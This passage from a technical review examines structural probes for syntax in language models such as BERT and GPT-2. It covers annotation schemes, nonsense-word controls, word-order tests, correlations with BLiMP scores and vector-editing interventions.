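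Tree height probably matters because DirProbe cannot recover an edge if its depth probe places a word below that word's dependent. In the SUD tree above, the probe has to place "has", "chased", "from", "room" and "the" each one level below the last. The UD tree has only three levels. Kulmizev and colleagues found that UD and SUD scored the same on sentences of up to ten words, but that SUD's accuracy fell faster as sentences got longer.

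UD also makes function words easy to attach. Under UD, "from" attaches to the noun just after it, "room", whereas under SUD it could attach to "chased" or "cat". UD has the same ambiguity with "room", which could attach to either word, so we would expect UD to lose accuracy on nouns. Kulmizev and colleagues found no such drop, which is the best evidence in the study that the vectors link content words directly.

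A fairer comparison would use only sentences whose UD and SUD trees have the same height. It would also include probes trained on an untrained model under both schemes. If those probes also scored higher on UD, the advantage would come from the trees rather than anything the model had learned.

### Semantic roles and phrases

The choice of formalism also affects other kinds of probe. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John bought a book", John is "Arg0" in the PropBank scheme, "Agent" in VerbNet and "Buyer" in FrameNet. The study's English data had 5 role labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet.

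They probed multilingual BERT on the same English sentences under all three schemes, and did the same for German. The probe learned how much weight to give each layer, and these weights differed between schemes even though the sentences and the model were the same. A claim that BERT encodes semantic roles in certain layers therefore holds only for a particular definition of those roles.

Phrase-structure grammar groups words into nested phrases, whereas dependency grammar links them in pairs. In "A dog chased the cat", "chased the cat" is a verb phrase. In the dependency tree, "chased" heads the whole sentence, so no subtree contains just those three words. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, calculated that dependency trees contain only 54% of the phrases in the Penn Treebank, whereas phrase-structure trees contain 97% of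 the word groups in dependency trees.

A distance between two words doesn't show which phrases contain them, so Arps and colleagues used linear classifiers instead of a structural probe. For each pair of neighbouring words, the classifiers predict the smallest phrase containing both and how its depth differs from that of the previous pair's phrase:

| Pair | Smallest phrase containing both | Depth | Change |
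|---|---|---|---|
| A, dog | noun phrase | 1 | |
| dog, chased | sentence | 0 | −1 |
| chased, the | verb phrase | 1 | +1 |
| the, cat | noun phrase | 2 | +1 |

These labels determine the tree, except for single-word phrases, which a third classifier predicts. On RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the method reached a labeled F1 score of 82.6%. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. A BERT model with trained word embeddings but otherwise random weights scored 51.4%, so a large part of the score doesn't require training the rest of the network.

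Recovering phrases is also weak evidence of which grammar a model has learned. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 models on artificially altered languages and probed them for phrase labels. Probe accuracy barely differed between the models with the usual position encodings.

### Sentences with the same dependency tree

Generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, uses phrase-structure trees with silent words and extra layers. No large treebank contains such trees, partly because linguists disagree about the details. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training an ordinary dependency probe and applying it to pairs of sentences whose dependency trees are identical but whose generative trees differ. If the probe's distances differ in the way generative theory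 predicts, the vectors may contain the extra structure.

One such pair is "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him". In the first, "they" has a role in both the wanting and the annoying, while in the second it has a role only in the annoying. Linguists call "want" a control verb and "seem" a raising verb. On a common generative analysis, a control verb takes a larger clause than a raising verb does, with an extra layer between "they" and the words after the main verb. The probe should therefore predict longer distances between them with "wanted".

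Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each type and tested eight models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The table shows the average predicted distances:

| Pair | Tree distance | Control | Raising | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they–annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 7 of 8 |
| they–him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | 8 of 8 |
| they–to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2 of 8 |
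| annoy–him (comparison) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | no overall difference |

The result for "to" is a problem for the generative explanation, because the extra layer should separate "they" from "to" as well. Kennedy suggests that the vector for "to" may encode structure differently because the word has little meaning of its own.

The difference could also come from the meaning of the verbs. According to *Control and raising* (Abeillé, 2024), HPSG, a rival theory, treats the contrast as mainly semantic, in that "want" gives its subject a role and "seem" doesn't. Kennedy replies that syntax and meaning can't be fully separated, and that either explanation would show that models encode more than a dependency tree. The reply is fair, but it gives up the specific claim about an extra layer.

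Dependency grammar offers another explanation. Raising verbs such as "began" and "tended" resemble auxiliaries. In "They were annoying him", where "were" is an auxiliary, "they" attaches directly to "annoying", at a distance of 1. If the vectors partly represent "began" as an auxiliary, all three distances from "they" would shrink and the distance between verb and object would not, as the extra-layer explanation also predicts.

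### The phase study

In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, Kennedy also applied the method to questions such as "What did she think he ate?" The probe on BERT-large connected "what" to the right verb in only 4,034 of 18,252 questions. In those 4,034, the two words were generally further apart when the embedded clause was finite (its verb has tense, as in "he ate"). Kennedy acknowledges that the model may simply distinguish finite clauses from others.

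*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* extends the experiment to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It interprets the results using phases, a concept from Minimalism, a version of generative grammar in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages, starting with the most deeply embedded words. Each completed stage is a phase, and later steps can reach only its outer edge. "What" starts as the object of "ate" and moves to the front of the question, passing through the edge of each phase on the way.

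The study compares three types of embedded clause:

| Clause | Question | Phases that "what" leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 3 |

The researchers applied probes trained on the English Web Treebank to 1,000 such sets of questions. They measured two distances and used the bare clause as the baseline.

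The first distance is between "what" and the embedded subject ("him" or "he"). It was longer with a finite clause in all 13 models, by a median of 0.10 to 0.50. The infinitival clause had a smaller effect, near zero or slightly negative in three models.

The second distance is between the embedded subject and its verb. In every model, this distance was shorter than the baseline in finite clauses (by 0.10 to 0.29) and longer in infinitival clauses (by 0.08 to 0.31). The paper argues that no account based on UD distance, word order or the amount of structure predicts this change of sign.

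Phase theory doesn't predict it either, unless we also assume that words in the same completed phase have more similar vectors. In a finite clause, one phase boundary separates the subject from the verb, but a larger phase contains them both. The paper proposes that the effect of the shared phase outweighs that of the boundary. Since the theory doesn't specify which effect is stronger, it could have accommodated a longer distance too.

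### Verb meaning, frequency and clause length

The three questions use different main verbs, so the verbs' meanings could explain the results. To control for this, the researchers used "expect" in both "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" In all 13 models, the subject and verb were again further apart in the infinitival clause than in the finite one. But in four models the finite distance was no longer below the bare baseline, so the control confirms which clause has the larger distance but not the change of sign.

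Frequency could also explain the effect, since "he ate" is much more common than "him eat". The finite distance was shorter for all 20 embedded verbs in 11 models and for at least 18 in the other two, so a few common phrases can't explain the effect. It could still reflect how often subject pronouns come right before tensed verbs.

Clause length is a confound because "to" separates "him" from "eat" in the infinitival question. To rule it out, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For example, they replaced the vector for "expect" with the vector for "think" and left the words of the question unchanged. They predicted that this swap would move "what" and "him" apart and "him" and "eat" closer together, and that the reverse swap would do the opposite.

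All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 models, at least one of the two swaps moved both distances as predicted. Swapping verbs of the same type usually had a much smaller effect. Clause length, agreement and word frequency within the question can't explain these shifts, because the words in the question stayed the same.

### An explanation from the training trees

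The study's main argument requires the UD distance between the embedded subject and its verb to be the same in all three questions. The researchers checked this with the spaCy parser, which uses a different annotation scheme, but they say the two schemes agree on the relevant edges.

UD's guidelines contradict this. Universal Dependencies' *xcomp* treats "them" in "We expect them to change their minds" as the object of "expect", which puts it two edges from "change", whereas the subject of a finite verb is one edge from its verb. The treebank used for training contains many such cases. In *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, tzshi (2018) counted 903 verbs with both an object and a complement of this kind, and a reply mentions "make" and "let", two of the study's four bare-clause verbs. "See him eat" has the same structure in Kennedy's diagram.

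Under these rules, the distances are:

| Question | Subject to its verb | "What" to subject | "What" to subject if "what" attaches to the main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| see him eat | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| expect him to eat | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| think he ate | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe's training should therefore produce a shorter distance between subject and verb in the finite clause. The intervening "to" could explain the longer distance in the infinitival clause, as the paper accepts. Together, these two effects would produce the change of sign even if phases played no role.

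The correct UD tree wrongly predicts that "what" and the subject are closer together in the finite question. But the prediction becomes right if the probe mistakenly attaches "what" to the main verb, and Kennedy's results show how often a probe fails to find the correct edge. This mistake is especially likely here because all 13 models process text from left to right, so the vector for "what" is the same in all three questions and can't indicate which verb it belongs to.

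The patching result also fits this explanation. "Expect" can take "him" as its object, but "think" normally can't. Replacing one verb's vector with the other's could therefore make the later vectors look more like those of a finite clause, which would move both distances in the observed directions.

Retraining the probes would help decide between the explanations. Researchers could alter the treebank so that pronouns like "him" attach to the embedded verb, which would make the subject–verb distance 1 in all three questions. If the finite distance remained shorter than the bare one, the training trees could no longer explain the difference. Kennedy's comparison of "wanted" and "seemed" doesn't need this correction, because UD gives both sentences the same tree.

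## Checking whether the probe relies on meaning or word order

A probe can score well on ordinary text without finding syntax, because meaning and position already predict many of the syntax tree's edges. Baselines measure how well these cues predict edges by themselves, but not whether a given probe uses them. To test that, researchers remove a cue without changing the tree, by replacing the words with nonsense or moving connected words apart, and check whether the probe still finds the edges.

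### Replacing content words with pseudowords

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell named their test sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which uses invented words in grammatical English. A Jabberwocky version of the example might be "A florn glipped the drusk". An English reader can parse it from the articles, the word order and the "-ed", and its tree is the same as the original sentence's.

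They took one-syllable pseudowords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular English endings, which gave 1,361 word forms. In the test set of the English Web Treebank, they then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random pseudowords that had the same detailed part-of-speech tag, such as "plural noun". They left function words unchanged. Each sentence kept its length, word order and annotated tree, so a probe that used only syntax should score the same on both versions.

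The probes themselves were trained on ordinary sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell fitted them to the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe on DSpr and the perceptron probe, which uses the same distance with a parser's loss, on UUAS. They compared the results with four baselines:

- **Chain:** each word links to the next.
- **Majority tree:** for each sentence length, they counted how often the training trees connect each pair of positions, then built the tree with the highest total count. Every 12-word sentence therefore gets the same tree. Above 40 words there were too few examples, so they used the chain.
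- **Layer 0:** a probe on the model's starting vectors, which contain each word's identity and position but no context.
- **Word vectors plus position:** a probe on FastText vectors joined to BERT's position vectors. FastText can build a vector for an unknown word from its letter sequences.

The chain and the majority tree ignore the words, so their scores are identical on the two versions.

All three models did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences with both probes. With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, but BERT remained 20.4 points above the word-plus-position baseline. The structural probe gave a less favourable picture:

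| Model | DSpr lead over the majority tree, ordinary text | Same lead, Jabberwocky |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 fell below even the chain, with a DSpr of 0.580 against 0.584.

Each probe had its own score, so these results can't show whether the loss or the score makes BERT look better in one case than in the other. The size of the lead also depends on the baseline. The majority tree is hard to beat on DSpr because it reflects which positions tend to be far apart in a tree.

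Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning, and that nobody should cite them as evidence about syntax alone. They explicitly make no claim about what the models encode. The probe's matrix was trained on text where meaning helps, so it would tend to keep directions that carry meaning, even if others carry syntax alone. A fairer test of the models would also train the probe on Jabberwocky sentences, but they didn't have enough pseudowords for that.

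### Whether unfamiliar words explain the drop

Words like "glipped" were not in the models' training data. A tokeniser splits such a word into fragments, perhaps "gl" and "ipped", and the resulting vectors may be unlike any the probe was trained on. The probe's score could then fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks meaning.

The handling of split words probably made this worse for GPT-2. When a tokeniser split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first fragment's vector. GPT-2's vector for "gl" can't reflect the "-ed" that follows, but BERT's and RoBERTa's can. GPT-2's fall below the chain may therefore be partly an artefact of this choice. Averaging the fragments' vectors or using the last one would be an easy check.

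Nonsense made from real words avoids the problem. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* replaces content words with others that occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to the head and the same relations to any dependents. For example, it replaces a verb that has an object with another verb that takes one. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak went further in removing meaning by generating ten versions of each sentence and keeping the one whose words occurred together least often in the corpus. In one of his examples, "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" becomes "The desk considered the sincerest airplane".

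The results differ widely:

| Study | Replacements | Model and score | Ordinary text | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall Maudslay and Cotterell | pseudowords | BERT, perceptron probe, UUAS | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| Chervenak | unrelated real words | BERT, structural probe, UUAS | 76.4 | 52.4 |
| *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* | real words, same grammatical context | multilingual BERT, DepProbe, UAS | 74.2 | 70.4 |
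| *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* | real words, same grammatical context | mGPT, DepProbe, UAS | 58.9 | 53.4 |

Multilingual BERT's loss was small, and a baseline, DepProbe on the model's context-free layer, lost almost as much. The baseline fell from 45.6 to 42.1 on the same English sentences, so multilingual BERT's lead shrank only from 28.6 points to 28.3. In the other four languages (Arabic, French, German and Russian), the lead changed by about two points or less. This suggests that what the model adds to its context-free embeddings hardly depends on whether the sentence makes sense.

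However, the test is mild. It replaced only 38% of the English tokens and 59% of the verbs, and some of the altered sentences still make sense. For example, "Talked to Craig and the Court today" became "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday". When the researchers matched replacements by part of speech alone, UAS fell further, to 66.0. That version removes more of the meaning, but it can also give an object to a verb like "sleep", so some of the further drop may come from ungrammatical sentences.

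Chervenak found a loss of 24 points on 500 sentences. On 68 sentences that two human raters both judged to match the originals in structure, UUAS fell from 78.2 to 56.6. The words were ordinary English, so strange fragments can't easily explain losses this large. The loss was also larger for edges between two content words than for edges involving a function word, as we would expect if the probe had relied on associations like the one between "baked" and "pizza".

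Two details make the result hard to interpret. Edges between articles and their nouns also became less accurate, even though the meaning of "the" can't have helped much. Chervenak reports no baselines on the nonsense sentences, so we can't tell how much accuracy any method that looks at the words would have lost. If the chain scores about 49 on his sentences, as it does on the Penn Treebank's test set, the probe barely beat it.

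Chervenak argues that a loss larger than the 11.8 points lost with pseudowords rules out unfamiliar words as the main cause. But the two losses come from different probes on different treebanks. A better experiment would test one model and one probe on the same sentences in their original, real-word and pseudoword versions, and score the baselines on all three. The evidence so far shows that meaning contributes to probe scores, but the contribution could be anywhere from a few points to more than twenty.

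### Moving connected words apart

Nonsense sentences keep normal word order, so checking whether the probe relies on it needs a different test. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* trained structural probes, and polar probes that also recover labels, on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B embeddings of ordinary text. The researchers then tested the probes on the English Web Treebank and on 80,000 sentences generated from a small grammar. The grammar let them vary one property at a time.

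The experiment varied the number of words between a subject and its verb by inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The tree distance between "mouse" and "moves" is always 1, but the probe's accuracy on this edge fell by about 40 percentage points when the two words were three positions apart.

Depth had a separate effect. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", the inner subject and verb, "fox" and "chases", stay adjacent however many clauses surround them. The probe's accuracy on the edge between them still fell as the number of clauses grew, as it does with depth in natural text. Within these nested sentences, however, the probe was more accurate on the inner subject–verb edges than on the outer ones. The inner pairs are deeper but closer together, so distance mattered more than depth.

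A noun between the subject and the verb caused a further problem. Take "The dog near the cat barked", which has these edges:

```
correct tree:     The–dog   dog–cat   near–cat   the–cat   dog–barked
typical error:    The–dog   dog–near  cat–barked the–cat   dog–barked
```

The probe often joined the verb to both nouns. A tree can't contain dog–barked, cat–barked and dog–cat together, because they form a loop. The extra edge therefore displaces the correct edge between the nouns. The edge between the preposition and its noun was also recovered less accurately. With just one such phrase, the polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones. BERT-large, whose vectors also use later words, did somewhat better than the two left-to-right models.

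These errors depend on more than word position. The probe was more accurate when the two nouns differed in number, as in "The dog near the cats barks", than when both could agree with the verb. It was less accurate when the researchers gave the verb the wrong ending for its subject. Adding or removing an "s" would not affect a probe that used only word positions. The vectors therefore reflect grammatical agreement, but too weakly to prevent the probe from linking the verb to the nearer noun.

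The researchers suggest several causes. Most edges in the training text connect neighbouring words, so training may have favoured nearby words. The models might also store trees in a form that no linear map can read, or fail to represent them correctly. Training a probe on sentences with more long edges would help separate these explanations. If accuracy on long edges then rose on new sentences, the vectors must already have encoded those edges.

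Despite their failures, the probes did much better overall than the raw vectors or a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence. Results for individual relations also suggest that the probes do more than join neighbours. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* plots accuracy against word distance for each relation in BERT-base. Accuracy falls steadily with the logarithm of distance for negation, auxiliaries and copulas. But it hardly changes for complement clauses, such as the link from "think" to "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", even though this relation covers the widest range of distances. The chain can't account for this pattern, because it scores zero on every edge between words that aren't neighbours.

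The same study also probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. UUAS never rose above 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. The paper concludes that knowing which words occur together is not enough to produce the usual results.

The score is suspiciously low, however. A random tree gets just under two edges right per sentence, or between 9% and 10% of the edges in these sentences, so the probe did no better than chance. This was true even at the embedding layer, where the vectors contain each word's identity and position. ELMo's layer 0 reached 26.8 on the Penn Treebank without any position information. A technical fault, such as a mismatch between tokens and words, could produce the same numbers, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

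### Why a surprising word is not a meaningless one

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also tested whether probes depend on how predictable the words are. It measured this by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word based on the preceding words. In "A dog chased the accountant", "accountant" has a higher surprisal than "cat" would. Surprisal had little or no effect on accuracy in natural text, and only weak, inconsistent effects in the generated sentences. The researchers therefore suggest that probes should handle nonsensical sentences better than long or deep edges.

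This seems to contradict the Jabberwocky results, but the two experiments removed different things. "Accountant" is a surprising thing for a dog to chase, but it is still a familiar noun that refers to a person. The model knows how such nouns behave, and so may the probe. A pseudoword takes away much more:

| Sentence | Words fit together in meaning | Words have a known meaning and part of speech |
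|---|---|---|
| A dog chased the cat | yes | yes |
| A dog chased the accountant | partly | yes |
| A desk married the rain | no | yes |
| A florn glipped the drusk | no | no, apart from endings and context |

Part of the drop on Jabberwocky sentences may occur because the model can't tell that a word like "florn" is a noun, so the probe loses grammatical information as well as meaning. A drop on "A desk married the rain" is better evidence that the probe relied on meaning, because each word's usual part of speech is still available.

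The results for multilingual BERT fit this account. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* confirms that language models assign lower probability to the vast majority of its nonsense sentences than to the originals, yet the probe lost only about four points. The much larger loss Chervenak found doesn't fit, which is another reason to repeat his experiment with baselines.

### Nonsense text in recent work

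Studies still do not routinely control for meaning. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which traces how BERT builds a parse layer by layer, lists semantic cues among its limitations and recommends that future studies use Jabberwocky sentences to address them.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) also uses nonsense, but without a structural probe. It tests six models, from Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The researchers gave each model ten labelled examples and asked whether a further sentence was grammatical. Some sentences followed ordinary grammar, and others followed an artificial rule based on position, such as inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word. The researchers estimated which 1% of neurons had the greatest effect on the answers, then repeated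 the experiment with every English word, including the articles, replaced by an invented one.

The neurons that mattered for ordinary English grammar largely overlapped with those that mattered for its nonsense version, and disabling the English set also lowered accuracy on the nonsense sentences. This suggests that some of the models' grammatical processing doesn't depend on meaning. The results are weaker evidence about syntax trees, because the ungrammatical examples were made by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject that sentence by noticing the misplaced article. Accuracy on the nonsense sentences was also closer to chance.

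*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to training data. The researchers randomly replaced content words in a large web corpus with others that had the same detailed part-of-speech tag, then trained separate language models on the original and altered text. They measured how well the models predicted words, but did not test whether a probe could find trees. The method would also supply what Hall Maudslay and Cotterell lacked, a way to train a probe on sentences in which meaning is no help. Researchers could make the same replacements in the training part of a treebank, keep the annotated trees, and fit the probe to the altered sentences.

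### A checklist for a new probe

Every test below needs the baselines as well as the probe, because a drop in performance that also appears with context-free vectors is weak evidence about the language model. Generated sentences also need careful statistics, because thousands of them may share a few templates and a small vocabulary. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* calculated its standard errors over its 1,000 matched sets of questions instead of treating all 3,000 questions as independent, which is a sensible approach.

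| Test | Example or method | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Position alone | Score the chain and the majority tree on the same sentences | The probe's lead is small, or its trees match the chain better than the true parses |
| Words without context | Fit the probe to layer 0, or to word vectors plus positions | The score is close to that of the full model |
| Long edges | Score edges between non-neighbours separately | Accuracy drops to the level of the context-free vectors after two or three words |
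| Added adverbs | "The dog quickly and quietly barked" | The edge dog–barked disappears as the gap grows |
| Intervening noun | "The dog near the cat barked" | "Cat" attaches to "barked", although the probe copes with adverbs over the same gap |
| Nested clauses | Add clauses around "the fox chases", keeping the two content words adjacent | Accuracy on fox–chases falls with depth |
| Real-word nonsense | "A desk married the rain" | The lead over the baselines shrinks, especially for edges between content words |
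| Pseudowords | "A florn glipped the drusk", with fragments averaged | The lead shrinks much more than with real words, which points to unfamiliar forms or lost parts of speech |
| Retraining on nonsense | Fit a new probe to nonsense versions of the training trees | The score on new nonsense sentences stays low; if it recovers, the original probe was at fault and the vectors do contain the tree |

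## Checking whether the model uses the tree the probe finds

A probe that passes every test in that checklist shows that a tree can be read from the vectors, but not that the model relies on the tree to predict words. A model could predict "bark" after "The dogs near the cat" just by tracking whether the first noun is singular or plural.

Some researchers look for signs that models use the tree by comparing probe scores with how well the models handle grammar. Others edit the vectors along the directions the probe uses and check whether the model's predictions change to fit the new tree.

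### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 32 open models of 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them unacceptable:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

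A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

Researchers trained three syntactic probes on each model: an ordinary structural probe, an orthogonal version of it, and a head-word probe that uses distances to pick each word's head. They ran the probes on the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and tested whether models from which the probes recovered better trees also got more of BLiMP's sentence pairs right.

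Such a link could arise without syntax, because a better model may have both better vectors and better grammar. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same detailed part of speech. GloVe vectors are older embeddings that ignore context. To check that the control probe also ignored context, they applied it to 500 words in ten different sentences each. A word's mapped vector hardly changed between sentences.

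Each row below is a separate regression of overall BLiMP accuracy on one probe's score. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the score explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
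| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

No syntactic probe predicted overall accuracy. The only significant predictor was the control probe, at the layers chosen for the head-word probe, and its slope was small.

Among the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement ("The girls hurt themselves", not "The girls hurt himself") had a significant link with a syntactic probe. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. The two probes are closely related and read the same layers, so their results do not independently confirm each other. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, but it did predict accuracy on irregular forms such as "broken" (p = 0.009), although it was designed to ignore syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore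 warn that an isolated link between a probe and a phenomenon may be spurious. This makes the anaphor result less certain but does not refute it.

### What the missing correlation shows

The study does not support using UUAS to rank models by their grammar. Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that probing does not reliably reveal a model's syntactic knowledge. There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion.

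The sample is small, with 32 models. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 60% of the time. The models are also less varied than 32 unrelated models would be, since they include four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia.

Accuracy may vary too little to reveal a relationship, because BLiMP's sentences come from templates and most of the models score highly. Agarwal and colleagues say that, for the head-word probe, accuracy varied too little to be predictable.

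Some of the accuracy scores may also be unreliable. Three of the 32 models are ELECTRA discriminators, which learn to spot replaced words rather than predict missing ones, so their sentence probabilities are a doubtful measure of how well they know grammar. Three inaccurate scores can be enough to hide a modest correlation in a sample this small.

Even a perfectly measured correlation across models would not test whether any one model uses its tree. Suppose every model used its tree to choose verb forms, but only some stored it in a form that a linear map can easily recover. UUAS would then vary while accuracy stayed the same, so the two would not correlate even though every model relied on its tree. Agarwal and colleagues state that they did not intervene on the vectors, so their results do not rule this out.

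### Critical edges

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside each model, using four difficult sets of pairs. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb must agree with "prints", so the critical edge is prints–aggravate. In a pair like "I know what the dog chased" and "I know that the dog chased", the critical edge is what–chased. They removed sentences whose Universal Dependencies tree lacks the critical edge, such as "The plays have alarmed her", where "have" agrees with "plays" but the tree attaches "plays" to "alarmed". This left 236 and 345 pairs in the two agreement sets and 972 and 885 in the two question sets.

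If the model relied on the edge, the probe should find it mostly in the pairs the model gets right. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

A match rate is hard to interpret without the success rates behind it. Suppose a probe finds the edge in 50 of 100 sentences, the model gets 80 pairs right, and the two are unrelated (the numbers are invented):

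| | Pair right | Pair wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Edge found** | 40 | 10 |
| **Edge missed** | 40 | 10 |

The match rate is 50%, and it would rise to only 70% even if the model got every pair right where the probe found the edge. The two kinds of mismatch also mean different things. In 10 sentences, the probe found the edge but the model got the pair wrong, which suggests that the model failed to use a tree the probe could read. In 40 sentences, the probe missed the edge but the model got the pair right, which may only show that the probe failed.

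The probe is likely to make errors on the agreement sentences, because other words separate the subject from the verb. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* found that how far apart two words are in a sentence helps predict whether a probe recovers the edge between them.

The agreement test also has a timing problem. A left-to-right model computes the probability of "aggravate" from the vector for "vase", before it computes the vector for "aggravate", so an edge read from the later vector can't have influenced the choice of verb. This applies to 21 of the 32 models. For the other 11, Agarwal and colleagues scored each sentence by hiding its words one at a time, but the probe reads vectors computed with the verb visible. The question pairs are a better test, because the vector for "chased" helps predict whether the sentence can end there.

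The last comparison tested whether a model's trees were better for sentences whose pairs it got right. At least five models had significantly higher UUAS on these sentences in only 8 of the 67 sets. However, this test is unlikely to find a difference when a model makes few errors.

### When parts of the tree become readable

A model might also fail at agreement because the right edge appears at the wrong layer. *Derivational Probing* tests this by splitting each tree into a clause skeleton (the main verb and its direct dependents) and the phrases below it. In "A dog chased the cat", the skeleton contains the edges chased–dog and chased–cat, and the phrases contain dog–A and cat–the.

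For each layer, the researchers trained a structural probe on a weighted average of that layer and all the layers beneath it. They then calculated an expected layer for each part of the tree, which is the average layer at which its UUAS improved:

```
expected layer = sum over layers ℓ of  ℓ × ( UUAS(ℓ) − UUAS(ℓ − 1) )
                 ÷ ( UUAS(last layer) − UUAS(0) )
```

If UUAS rose from 40% at layer 0 to 60% at layer 1 and 80% at layer 2, then stayed there, the expected layer would be (1 × 20 + 2 × 20) / 40 = 1.5.

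The researchers used 50,000 automatically parsed single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the phrases had lower expected layers than the skeleton in every type of sentence, which suggests that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the phrases and the skeleton emerged at about the same layers.

The BERT result may have a simpler explanation. An article is usually next to its noun, while a verb is often several words from its subject, so small phrases may come first partly because their edges are shorter. Comparing phrase edges and skeleton edges of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of edge type.

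To connect timing with behaviour, the researchers tested BERT on 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base got 984 right and BERT-large 983. The skeleton tended to appear earlier in the failures than in the successes in BERT-base, but later in BERT-large. They conclude that there is an optimal time for assembling the clause.

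That conclusion rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, with effects in opposite directions. The error bars show variation between training runs of the probe, not the uncertainty from having so few failures. The two failures the paper illustrates are also odd. They are "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "senators" as the subject. Both nouns before the verb are plural, so a model that agreed with the wrong noun would still choose "avoid". Because the sentences differ only in their subject, something about their shared wording may have caused the errors, rather than the timing of the tree.

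### Editing the tree inside BERT

Interventions test more directly whether the model uses the tree. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". With "were", "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, so "dog" attaches to "boy". With "was", "the dog was falling" is a separate clause, so "dog" attaches to "falling".

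They trained structural probes on every layer of a BERT-large model. For each sentence they then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the word vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output fitted one of the two parses:

```
start:    z′ = the model's own vectors at layer k
repeat:   z′ ← z′ − step × gradient of probe loss(z′, chosen parse)
finish:   pass z′ through the layers after k and read the predicted word
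```

If the later layers use the information the probe extracts, editing the vectors towards the plural parse should make "were" more likely, and editing them towards the singular parse should make "was" more likely. Comparing the two edits helps to rule out general damage to the vectors, which would not be expected to favour the matching verb each time.

Distance probes produced the expected shifts. With a three-layer neural network as the probe, editing the vectors toward the plural parse at any layer from 4 to 21 made plural words significantly more likely than editing them toward the singular parse. Results were similar for sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the parse determines whether the missing word is an adverb or a noun or pronoun. The linear distance probe had weaker effects, and depth probes had no consistent effect. In a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions,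 no probe produced consistent changes, even though the probes found trees in its vectors just as well.

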